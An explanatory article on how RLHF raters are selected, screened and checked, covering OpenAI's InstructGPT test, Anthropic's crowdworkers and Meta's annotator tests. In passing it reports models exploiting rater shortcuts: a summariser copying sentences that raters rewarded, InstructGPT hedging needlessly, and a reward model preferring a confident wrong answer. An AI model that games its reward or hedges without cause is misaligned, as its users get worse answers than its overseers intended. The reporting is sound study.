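# Who rates chatbot responses: how outside contractors are selected and whether they must be qualified

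## How a chatbot response is rated and what the rating is used for

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' responses. Some sources call them labelers, annotators, tutors or trainers. Most are contractors, meaning they do not work for the developer whose model they judge. An outside company, or vendor, such as Scale AI or Appen, recruits and supplies them, either as its own employees or as freelancers. Developers use the raters' judgements to train and evaluate their models.

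The number of raters varies widely between projects. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions for a single public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA (*HelpSteer3-Preference*).

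Users ask chatbots about all kinds of subjects, so raters encounter questions they could not answer themselves. For *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) interviewed Google contract workers who judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise in them. How much that matters depends on what raters have to do with an answer and how their ratings are used.

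### One prompt and two responses

A rater might see two responses, side by side, to a user who asks what dose of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, to start on for high blood pressure. The responses described here are invented, but the instructions that Alba obtained from Google's raters included evidence about lisinopril dosage as one of their examples. Response A gives 10 milligrams once a day, the usual starting dose for an adult, in two plain sentences. Response B gives 40 milligrams and is longer, with headings and sensible advice about salt and exercise.

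Before scoring, the rater checks the prompt against a list of reasons to skip it. The list Wang and colleagues published includes personal data, events after July 2024, and requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Raters using it would almost certainly skip the lisinopril question. Ouyang and colleagues kept such questions, and for their final evaluation they told raters to treat medical advice as a "high stakes" domain, where greater helpfulness could not make up for slightly less truthfulness. So whether a rater without medical knowledge sees the question depends on the project.

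If it gets through, the rater uses the NVIDIA form to score each response from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. Following the user's instruction counts under correctness. The form also has checkboxes for particular faults, such as incorrect information or an unwarranted refusal. A rater who knows the dose ticks "contains incorrect information" for Response B and gives it perhaps a 2 for correctness and a 2 for helpfulness. A rater who neither knows the dose nor looks it up gives both fluent answers a 5 for correctness and can separate them only by thoroughness and layout, where Response B does well.

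The rater then marks one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marks both as invalid. Raters can't record a tie, and one who sees no difference should lean towards the shorter response. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, encouraged ties. The strength of the preference has to match the gap between the two helpfulness scores, and a gap of two points or more permits "much better". So the rater who knows the dose records A as much better, while the rater who doesn't probably records B as slightly better. Each rater also writes 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each response and 10 to 50 words on the choice.

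Other forms split the comparison into separate criteria. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI graders, has raters pick a winner for each of relevance to the instruction, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and give two or three sentences of reasons for each choice. A rater who notices that one response is more accurate can therefore credit it for that while preferring the other response's manner.

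Raters also have to decide how much an error matters. One example in the Google guidelines was an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that misdated the film *Moonwalker* by five years, which raters were to treat as a minor error. In a similar example about a football final, Wang and colleagues told their raters to prefer a response with the right winner but the wrong date and city over one that got only the winner wrong. Most people can make those judgments, but it is much harder to tell from the text whether a dose of 40 milligrams instead of 10 is a minor error or a dangerous one.

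The time raters have to check a response varies. Alba saw documents with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Raters were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and did not need to do a rigorous fact check when they assessed helpfulness. Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by Appen, said that an AI system flagged raters for taking too long, which Google disputed. Conditions on Outlier, Scale AI's freelance platform, seem looser. Eliza Partika, a journalist interviewed for Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), worked mostly in 30-minute blocks. She scored real, anonymised chats against a rubric (a written list of criteria) and looked up any science or maths that came up. Three minutes may well be enough to check one claim, such as the starting dose of lisinopril, but it is not enough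 to check a response with a dozen such claims.

Finally, more than one person rates or reviews each item. Wang and colleagues had three to five raters judge each pair independently. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, Scale AI had at least two people review each rating, in addition to automated checks.

### Training: what one choice does to a model

The developer mainly keeps a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with a record of which one the rater judged better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements. Developers first collect many of them, then train a reward model, a second model used only to predict which response raters would prefer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

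The reward model usually rests on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, each a single number, that the reward model assigns to responses A and B as answers to the prompt. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

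To train the reward model, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the rater's choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

"Chosen" is the response the rater picked, and "rejected" is the other one. The loss is close to zero when the model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected response's score rises relative to the chosen one's. Neither formula has a term for who the rater was, how long the rater took, or whether the choice was right.

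Now put the lisinopril pair in. Say the reward model currently scores A at 0.5 and B at 0, so that it predicts a 62% chance of a rater choosing A. If the rater does choose A, the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47 (in natural logarithms). If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97. Training then raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one, each in proportion to how improbable the model had thought the choice. Treat the two scores as free numbers and take one step of size 1:

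| | r(A), 10 mg | r(B), 40 mg | Predicted chance that a rater chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.00 | 62% |
| After the rater chooses A | 0.88 | −0.38 | 78% |
| After the rater chooses B | −0.12 | 0.62 | 32% |

The wrong choice moves the model further than the right one, precisely because the model had been leaning the right way.

More raters help only if they err in different directions. Over many judgements of the same pair, the loss is smallest when r(A) − r(B) equals the logarithm of the odds that raters choose A. If 30% of them choose B by accident, the gap shrinks to log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the reward model still ranks A first. If 60% choose B because they don't know the dose and B looks more thorough, the gap is about −0.41 however many such raters are hired, and the reward model ranks B first even though its dose is wrong.

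A real reward model computes every score from the same internal parameters, so training can't change two scores without affecting others. Raising the score of B also raises the scores of responses that resemble B, and the resemblance may be only in length or headings, not in what they say about lisinopril. The English reward model of Wang and colleagues shows a similar effect. On a benchmark where one response in each pair is known to be better, the model preferred a concise good response to a concise bad one 84.6% of the time, but the figure fell to 59.8% when the bad response was long. This happened even though the guidelines had told raters to use length only as a tie-breaker. For the reward model for other languages, the figure fell by only 6.4 points in the same comparison, so a large drop is not inevitable. The two datasets differ in many ways, and it is hard to say which difference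 explains the smaller drop.

One ranking can also produce many preference pairs. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. A rater who puts the worst of the nine at the top gets eight of those pairs wrong. In the last stage of training, the chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model supplied every score, with a penalty to keep the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model therefore applied the raters' mistakes to responses that no rater had read. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the chatbot on the preference pairs without a reward model, but the pairs still contain the raters' mistakes.

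The choice of reward model makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against two of their reward models, one English and one multilingual. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one.

### Measurement: the same task with different consequences

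Developers also use this kind of comparison to find out whether one model is better than another. Raters compare a response from each model, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer its response. Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. Google told Alba that ratings do not "directly impact" the output of its models.

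When ratings are used to measure a chatbot, a rater's error distorts the score but doesn't change the chatbot. If the better model should win a share w of the comparisons, and raters pick the wrong winner at random in a share e of them, the measured win rate is e + w(1 − 2e). With w at 80% and e at 20%, the measured rate is 68%. This understates the improvement, but the developer can still tell which model is better, and can repeat the test with better raters. When the errors are in training data, the developer has to find the bad pairs and train the model again. One-sided errors are worse in both testing and training. If raters consistently prefer answers that confidently state a wrong dose, for example, the wrong model can win the test.

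The instructions to raters can also differ between training and evaluation. In training, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the order for the final evaluation, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. A rater who followed the instructions could therefore have favoured the fuller answer about lisinopril in training and marked it down in the evaluation.

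If the raters who supply the training data cannot spot a wrong dose, raters like them will also miss it when they score the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues also used raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original raters. This is decent evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 particular people. But the new raters came from the same vendors, so the check could not reveal gaps in knowledge that both groups shared.

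### What "qualified" can mean

A vendor can truthfully call a rater qualified and mean any of four quite different things.

Being qualified may mean having the language ability to read both responses easily and write a clear reason for preferring one. Wang and colleagues required fluency for their multilingual pool, and a Scale AI spokesman told Nieman Lab that journalists make good general contributors largely because they read and write well. Raters hired on this basis are generalists who can tell which of the two lisinopril responses reads better.

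Being qualified may mean applying the developer's guidelines as the developer would, which includes knowing, for instance, that a major factual error outweighs tidy formatting. A developer can test this by comparing a candidate's ratings with those of its own researchers. A high score is evidence of subject knowledge only if the test included questions on the subject and the researchers rated those responses correctly.

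A rater needs to know the subject to see unaided that 40 milligrams is wrong. Raters hired for that knowledge are specialists. Vendors can seldom observe knowledge directly, so they rely on signs of it. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and engineering prompts and work experience in software engineering for code, but required neither for general prompts. These signs are rough, since a person can earn a chemistry degree without learning the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug.

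A formal credential is an even narrower requirement. An undated Prolific advert, *AI Trainer*, sought medical doctors with a current licence or registration and recent clinical experience to compare and rate answers to clinical scenarios. A licence is useful because a vendor can verify it. However, an experienced nurse, who would not meet the advert's terms, would very likely catch the error about lisinopril, while a doctor in a specialty that never prescribes the drug might have to look it up.

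### What the usual checks can detect

Most vendors and developers first give candidates a screening test, which consists of trial work they must pass before getting paid rating tasks. For the first HelpSteer dataset, candidates took a training course and then completed preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join. Such tests identify people who cannot follow the guidelines, but they cover only the subjects tested and do not show whether a rater later gets tired or hands the work to someone else.

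After hiring, the vendor continues to test raters by mixing items with known answers into the ordinary tasks and comparing the rater's judgement with the stored one. The simplest are attention checks, which anybody who is reading will pass. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of when people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, excluded 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. An item containing the lisinopril pair would detect ignorance as well as carelessness, but somebody who knows the dose would have to write it.

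Duplicate ratings measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often two raters judge the same item alike. They are good at exposing individual mistakes but bad at exposing a mistake that most of the raters share, and the usual way of resolving disagreement can make this problem worse. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each pair that were closest together, discarded the pair if those three were still too far apart, and otherwise averaged them. Suppose five raters judge the lisinopril pair on the study's scale, which runs from −3 (A much better) to +3 (B much better), and give ratings of −3, −2, +1, +2 and +2. The three closest ratings are the last three, and their average rounds to +2. The method therefore discards the ratings from the two raters who knew the answer, and the dataset records the response with the wrong dose as better.

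The same procedure inflates the agreement statistics. The dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and Wang and colleagues attribute the high value partly to the filtering. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That rate is not corrected for chance, so it is not directly comparable to the kappa, and neither figure measures accuracy.

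Raters can disagree without either of them making a mistake. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small and the questions were largely a matter of taste, but if people agree with themselves about two-thirds of the time, it would be odd to expect two strangers to agree much more often. Agreement ought to be higher on factual questions, such as the correct dose of a drug.

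Unlike a duplicate rater, a reviewer sees the first rater's scores and reasons. The reviewer can catch a score that contradicts its explanation, or a reason too vague to mean anything. To catch a factual error, the reviewer must know the subject or look it up. On the NVIDIA form, raters had to omit from their written reasons any links they had used for fact-checking, so a reviewer who read "Response 2 is accurate" could not tell from that reason what, if anything, the rater had consulted.

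### Human raters beside AI graders in 2026

Human rating is now one of several sources of training signal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to RLHF. In mathematics and coding, a program can check an answer against a known solution without a rater. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write a rubric and have another language model judge whether a response meets each criterion, then combine the results into one score. A rubric for the lisinopril question might include "gives 10 milligrams once a day as the usual starting dose". An AI grader could apply that criterion thousands of times, and the medical knowledge would have to come from whoever wrote it.

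Even so, raters are still needed. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning a pre-trained model with human goals or values. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section headed "Crowd workers". The following month, Claru's *AI Prompt Quality Rater* (2026) offered $35 to $55 an hour for scoring batches of 20 to 50 responses.

When models are evaluated, humans often serve as a check on the AI graders. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a newly trained model with its starting version. By majority vote of four AI judges, the trained model won 63.3% of comparisons and lost 13.3%. By majority vote of human raters, it won 50.7% and lost 8.7%, with far more ties. Because those raters were not experts, the paper treats the human result as only a rough diagnostic. *QUEST* (2026) had four raters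 rank long research reports from four AI systems on 100 tasks, with the systems' names hidden and the order shuffled. The raters considered readability, insight, comprehensiveness and instruction-following, but not factual accuracy.

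## OpenAI's screening test for the InstructGPT raters

OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT with its own screening test and published the criteria and pass marks. The test dates from an early stage of the field, and OpenAI has since used physicians and other professionals for some of its evaluations. But the test's central idea, filtering raters by their agreement with researchers, is still common. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure in those terms, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with experts as one of two standard screening criteria, along with agreement among raters.

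InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022, according to the company's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Other firms use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own software, so the preferences of about 40 raters affected every customer who kept the default.

### Why OpenAI began to manage its raters

In an earlier project, OpenAI had left the selection of raters to Scale AI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave Scale short instructions and about 100 worked examples (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Raters then picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or a news article. Scale trained a few trusted raters, collected items on which several of them agreed, and mixed those items into its freelancers' work. It removed freelancers who did badly on them.

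The resulting model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and raters can check for copying very quickly. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had judged something other than the quality the researchers intended, and that fast, continuous data collection had kept the researchers from noticing in time. Scale's checks may also have contributed. They mainly compared freelancers with trusted raters, so a shortcut that both groups took would have passed as good work.

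On the Reddit task, two researchers picked the same summary 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater 38%. Guessing would give 25%. The raters seem to have agreed with one another a little more than with the researchers, although the 38% has a margin of 5 points either way. The body of the paper gives 46% for agreement between researchers and raters, but its table gives that figure for pairs of raters.

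### Close contact with raters in 2020

For the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues managed the raters themselves. They counted a summary as good if they judged it good, and said they hired raters because they could not do enough comparisons alone. They first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early hires, then wrote instructions for a larger group.

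New raters came from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and from two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. They first did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

After training, raters could ask Stiennon and colleagues questions in a shared chat room and during office hours, and the researchers sometimes held video calls with individual raters to discuss disagreements. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's tasks came from a common pool, so the researchers could show raters where they differed. Raters also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had read the post first. The researchers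 paid raters by the hour, not by the comparison, and dismissed the lowest performers.

Agreement with the researchers rose to 77%, against 73% between two researchers. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because raters now chose between two summaries, and guessing would give 50%. A rough correction, which puts them on the same scale as kappa, is to subtract the chance rate from the observed rate and divide by one minus the chance rate:

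| | Agreement expected by chance | Researcher and rater | Two researchers | Researcher and rater, corrected | Two researchers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit task | 25% | 38% | 61% | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 50% | 77% | 73% | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, so an easier task probably does not explain the change. Instead, the raters' judgments moved closer to the researchers'. The 77% figure somewhat overstates their agreement because it covers only comparisons between summaries from one small model. The estimate for the training data as a whole is 73%, or 0.46 after correction, which is still far above 0.17.

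It is hard to say how much of this came from the close contact, because Stiennon and colleagues also switched to collecting data in large batches, built their own rating website and dismissed weak raters, and they had no comparison group. Conversation does seem to help, since agreement among the researchers reached about 95% when they discussed comparisons with each other. They had presumably settled questions such as how to trade off coverage against clarity, and raters who could ask questions in a chat room could settle the same things.

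The method took thousands of rater hours and much of the researchers' time. It suited the task unusually well because raters could check a summary's accuracy against the post, and the researchers had restricted the data to forums that the general population could understand. The researchers could read the post too, so agreement with them was a reasonable standard.

### The four parts of the test

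InstructGPT had to do far more than summarise. Its prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers and included requests for stories, factual answers, rewriting and advice, some of them on controversial subjects. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful responses. They designed a test for those two qualities and gave it to candidates from Upwork and Scale AI:

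| Part | What candidates did | What the researchers looked at | Soft cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Marked sensitive prompts and responses | Agreement with the researchers' own marks | 75% |
| Ranking | Ranked several responses to a customer's prompt by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Writing | Answered a small set of sensitive prompts that needed nuance | Average score from the researchers, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 6 |
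| Self-report | Named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | Range of groups covered by the team as a whole | None |

"Sensitive" meant anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, whether because it was toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used the self-report instead, which relied entirely on candidates' opinions of themselves.

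The researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results, looking for people who did well on all four parts. They did not report how many candidates took the test or how many items it had, so readers can't tell how selective it was.

A cut-off of 75% for rankings is quite demanding, given that OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time on summaries. Luck can also affect who passes. On a test of 100 independent comparisons, a candidate who would agree with the researchers 73% of the time in the long run would reach 75% a little over a third of the time. OpenAI was therefore sensible to treat the cut-offs as soft, because scoring a point or two above or below them means very little.

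### Agreement with researchers and knowledge of the subject

Three of the test's four parts compared candidates' answers with the researchers' or used marks the researchers gave, and the fourth relied on what candidates said about themselves. The test mainly measured one kind of qualification, the ability to apply the developer's standards, along with some skill in writing. It did not test knowledge of a subject.

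The ranking part could have tested such knowledge by accident, but candidates would have gained from it only where the researchers' own ranking was right. If a researcher had preferred the longer answer about lisinopril, missing the wrong dose, a candidate who made the same mistake would have scored higher on that item than a doctor who caught it.

The emphasis on sensitive text is also striking because raters marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content. Open questions, whose answers have to come from outside the prompt, made up 12.4% of customers' prompts in the same data. Many open questions are easy to look up, so that figure overstates the need for specialists. Still, raters probably lacked knowledge they needed at least as often as they encountered a slur or a political provocation.

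The test is defensible because OpenAI mainly needed people who would apply one set of criteria consistently. The largest category of prompts, at 45.6%, was text generation, such as writing a short story about a bear at the beach, which doesn't take a degree to judge. If each of 40 raters used a private standard, the reward model would learn a mixture of them. A shared standard lets the researchers change an instruction and expect the model's behaviour to follow.

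Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT then hedged too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that their instruction had partly caused the hedging.

During the work, OpenAI's researchers generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise for. Some raters used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they could not speak, rather than skipping them. The rule works when a rater recognises that a question is too hard, as most people would with a page of tax law. It works much less well for the lisinopril pair, because both answers are easy to read and nothing in the wrong one shows that it is wrong.

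A second contractor would also probably not have checked a mistake of that kind, since only one rated most comparisons, for reasons of cost. If raters skip specialist prompts instead, the reward model is trained on few examples of good and bad specialist answers, yet it still has to score such answers in the last stage of training. Ouyang and colleagues did not report how often raters skipped prompts, or on which subjects.

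### Raters who did not take the test

The second group of raters had not taken the screening test, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters. Ouyang and colleagues called them held-out labelers because they had produced none of the training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% (± 1.3) of the time, compared with 72.6% (± 1.5) for the screened raters.

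The held-out raters, who skipped the test, agreed with each other more than the raters who passed it, but this does not show that screening produced worse raters. Agreement depends heavily on what raters have to compare. In the 2020 summarisation project, raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Most of the InstructGPT training comparisons were between responses from similar models, which can be hard to rank, while the held-out raters worked on evaluations that included much weaker models. Ouyang and colleagues did not say that the two groups rated the same items. Screening may also have brought in people who noticed different things, as the self-report was meant to do, and such a group could disagree more.

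Higher agreement also does not necessarily mean better judgement. Suppose two raters, working independently, each pick the better of two responses 84% of the time. They will agree on about 73% of pairs, because 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. Two raters who each pick the better response only 16% of the time will agree just as often. Real raters are unlikely to be that bad overall, but they could be on a narrow subject.

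The held-out group's ratings show that screening was unnecessary for the paper's broadest finding, that InstructGPT was more useful than GPT-3. These raters came from the same vendors and reached that verdict without having taken a screening test. This was fairly easy to judge, since GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task at all. The comparison doesn't show whether unscreened raters would have produced worse training data, because they produced none. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to give both groups the same pairs to rate, including some with known right answers, and then train a reward model on each group's choices.

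In a different experiment, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups, and tested how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They did this for each group in turn, with three random starting points. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time. (An appendix swaps the labels on these two figures, but the main text is clear.) Two raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a new rater's choice nearly as well as another rater's choice would have.

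However, all five groups consisted of training raters, who had passed the screening test. The result is evidence that preferences learned from some members of a selected team carry over to its other members. It is not evidence about unscreened raters or about whether a cardiologist would have made the same choices.

In the closest thing to a test of filtering, the 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues left out the work of raters with lower agreement, and the reward model did not become more accurate. They concluded that the weaker data were still worth having. This is only mild evidence against very strict screening. Those raters had already passed the training stage, so the truly careless were probably gone, and any gain in quality had to make up for the loss of data. Accuracy also meant how well the model predicted raters' choices, which is a poor way to detect a mistake that the raters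 share.

In 2020, taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. By that measure, adding two raters helped about as much as one could hope a stricter test would. But it tripled the cost of each comparison, and the researchers usually preferred to spend the money on more comparisons.

### Who the raters were and whose preferences the model learned

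Both projects sent raters a voluntary, anonymous survey. Each survey got about 20 replies, so one person accounts for roughly five percentage points, and only large differences between the two columns are meaningful.

| | Stiennon and colleagues, 21 replies | Ouyang and colleagues, 19 replies |
|---|---|---|
| American | 45% | 17% |
| Filipino | 30% | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 0% | 22% |
| High school as highest level | 14% | 11% |
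| Undergraduate degree | 57% | 53% |
| Master's degree | 23% | 37% |
| Doctorate | 5% | 0% |

About three-quarters of the InstructGPT raters were under 35, and they were fairly evenly split between men and women. Nine in ten of those who replied had a degree, but the published results give only the level of education, not the subject. All 19 agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. The satisfaction questions covered pay, enjoyment and repetition, but not whether raters felt they knew enough to judge the responses.

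Both papers list their raters by name, and at least six names appear in both lists, so some of the InstructGPT raters had already worked closely with OpenAI's researchers on the summaries. Their agreement with the researchers may have come as much from that experience as from any quality a one-off test could detect.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of raters, who were paid to follow instructions that the researchers had written. The researchers' own preferences also influenced the model, through those instructions and through the answers they gave in the chat room. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. The researchers said they were not claiming that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.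 They also suggested that for text affecting a minority, developers might want to give more weight to raters from that minority.

Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues thought agreement with researchers was a fair standard for summaries, but probably an inappropriate one for tasks on which people disagree about what good behaviour is. For those tasks, they wanted developers to hire raters from the groups that the technology would affect. The InstructGPT test did this only to a small extent. OpenAI asked candidates which groups they understood, but then scored their judgement of sensitive text against the researchers' labels, so a candidate who recognised an insult that the researchers had missed would have scored lower.

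Both papers treat the choice of raters mainly as a question of values and background. A broader team might well have changed how InstructGPT handled religion or politics, but it would have improved the answer about lisinopril only if the one contractor who saw the question happened to know the dose.

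## Anthropic's crowdworkers and Meta's tested annotators

OpenAI used a screening test to choose its InstructGPT raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, hired crowdworkers without an entry test and largely let them judge as they saw fit. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta gave candidates four tests, with stricter pass marks than OpenAI's. Neither Anthropic nor Meta tested whether raters knew the subjects they would be judging.

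### Selection by writing at Anthropic

Anthropic's workers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn, a worker saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from it. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. For a separate dataset on harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response.

Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Bai and colleagues invited only workers in the United States with the site's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon grants based on past work. They had tried the general and international pools and found the quality considerably lower, though they judged this from spot-checks, not a systematic study. They also hired people on Upwork and vetted them about as lightly.

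The researchers selected workers after the work had started. They assessed only the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. Workers who did well joined a "select" group, which came to about 30 people, half of them from Upwork. The researchers talked with this group daily on Slack.

This rested on a conjecture that people who write well and hold more interesting conversations also judge responses better. That's plausible, and reading a conversation takes a researcher much less effort than redoing its comparisons. However, one result in the paper counts against the conjecture. Workers also reviewed one another's conversations, and the researchers considered using their performance as reviewers to estimate how well they wrote. The reviewing scores agreed poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks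 of the conversations. The scores were noisy, so this doesn't refute the conjecture, but a strong link between writing and judging ought to have shown up despite the noise.

Bai and colleagues also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But the crowd was quite small. The finished datasets held about 162,000 comparisons, and if 20 people supplied 80% of them, each made about 6,500 on average. One person's preference for long answers, for example, could therefore have affected thousands of the comparisons used to train the reward model.

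The method of payment affected how many comparisons workers supplied. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, while Upwork makes it easy to pay by the hour, so the Mechanical Turk workers had a reason to work quickly. They supplied 80% to 85% of the select group's comparisons in a typical week, although they made up only about half of the group.

### Why Anthropic did not filter by agreement

Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with OpenAI's results. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.26, between the 0.17 and 0.54 for OpenAI's two summarisation projects. The 63% figure is based on only about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 5 points. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

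Anthropic's researchers knew that the usual remedy is to mix items with known answers into everyone's work. This requires a stable set of items, which they didn't have because workers wrote their own prompts and the researchers kept replacing the model.

Agreement between workers was also a poor guide. Workers who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the two responses were harder to tell apart, so a cut-off would have removed some of them and kept those who asked easy questions. This is a good argument against filtering by agreement when raters choose their own topics, but a much weaker one against giving every candidate the same short test before they start. Anthropic could have given such a test without changing the conversations.

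### What Anthropic asked of workers on accuracy

Workers read that "lying isn't helpful", and the detailed instructions asked them to fact-check specific claims and be very suspicious of every web link. For important questions, they were to favour a humbler answer that encouraged the user to seek expert advice. Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and evidently they didn't get much. Workers often preferred responses with links that led nowhere, though one click would have shown this. Finding the wrong dose in the lisinopril pair would take more effort, because it requires a search.

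The reward model had a similar weakness. Anthropic's researchers tested it on comparisons they had prepared earlier, and it picked the better response 86% of the time. Its three most confident errors all involved a choice between an admission of ignorance and a thorough, well-written answer that was misleading. In the worst case, it strongly preferred an explanation of US presidential elections with 270 electors in total and 250 votes needed to win. (The real numbers are 538 and 270.)

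The researchers had written that answer themselves, and the reward model had learned only from text by other models, which may be why it misjudged the answer. A worker who did not check the numbers would probably have misjudged it too. Still, the larger models gave more truthful answers on a standard benchmark after training. Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty, and thought that methods other than human feedback might teach it better.

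### Meta's four tests

Meta put its candidates through a much longer procedure:

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the opening section to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| Sensitive topics | 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two answers to write | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
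| Quality | 31 questions that asked candidates to grade answers and to rank answers to the same prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Writing | Responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts, which candidates chose themselves | An average above 4 |

To pass the quality test, a candidate must agree with Meta on more than 26 of 31 questions, or at least 87%, whereas OpenAI's soft cut-off was 75%. Although the test is short, it separates candidates fairly well. If the questions are independent, a candidate who agrees with Meta 90% of the time in the long run would pass about four times in five, while one who agrees 80% of the time would pass less than one time in four.

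Such a high passing score also suggests that the questions had fairly clear answers, since OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another less often than that on summaries. Meta collected answers from several team members before setting the test, presumably to find questions they agreed on. Candidates who passed had shown they could apply Meta's standards to clear cases.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect training data, questions whether these tests applied to raters or only to the people who wrote example responses for the model to imitate. The tests probably applied to both groups, since the appendix that describes them covers both kinds of work and two of the four tests included ranking.

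### Volume and agreement

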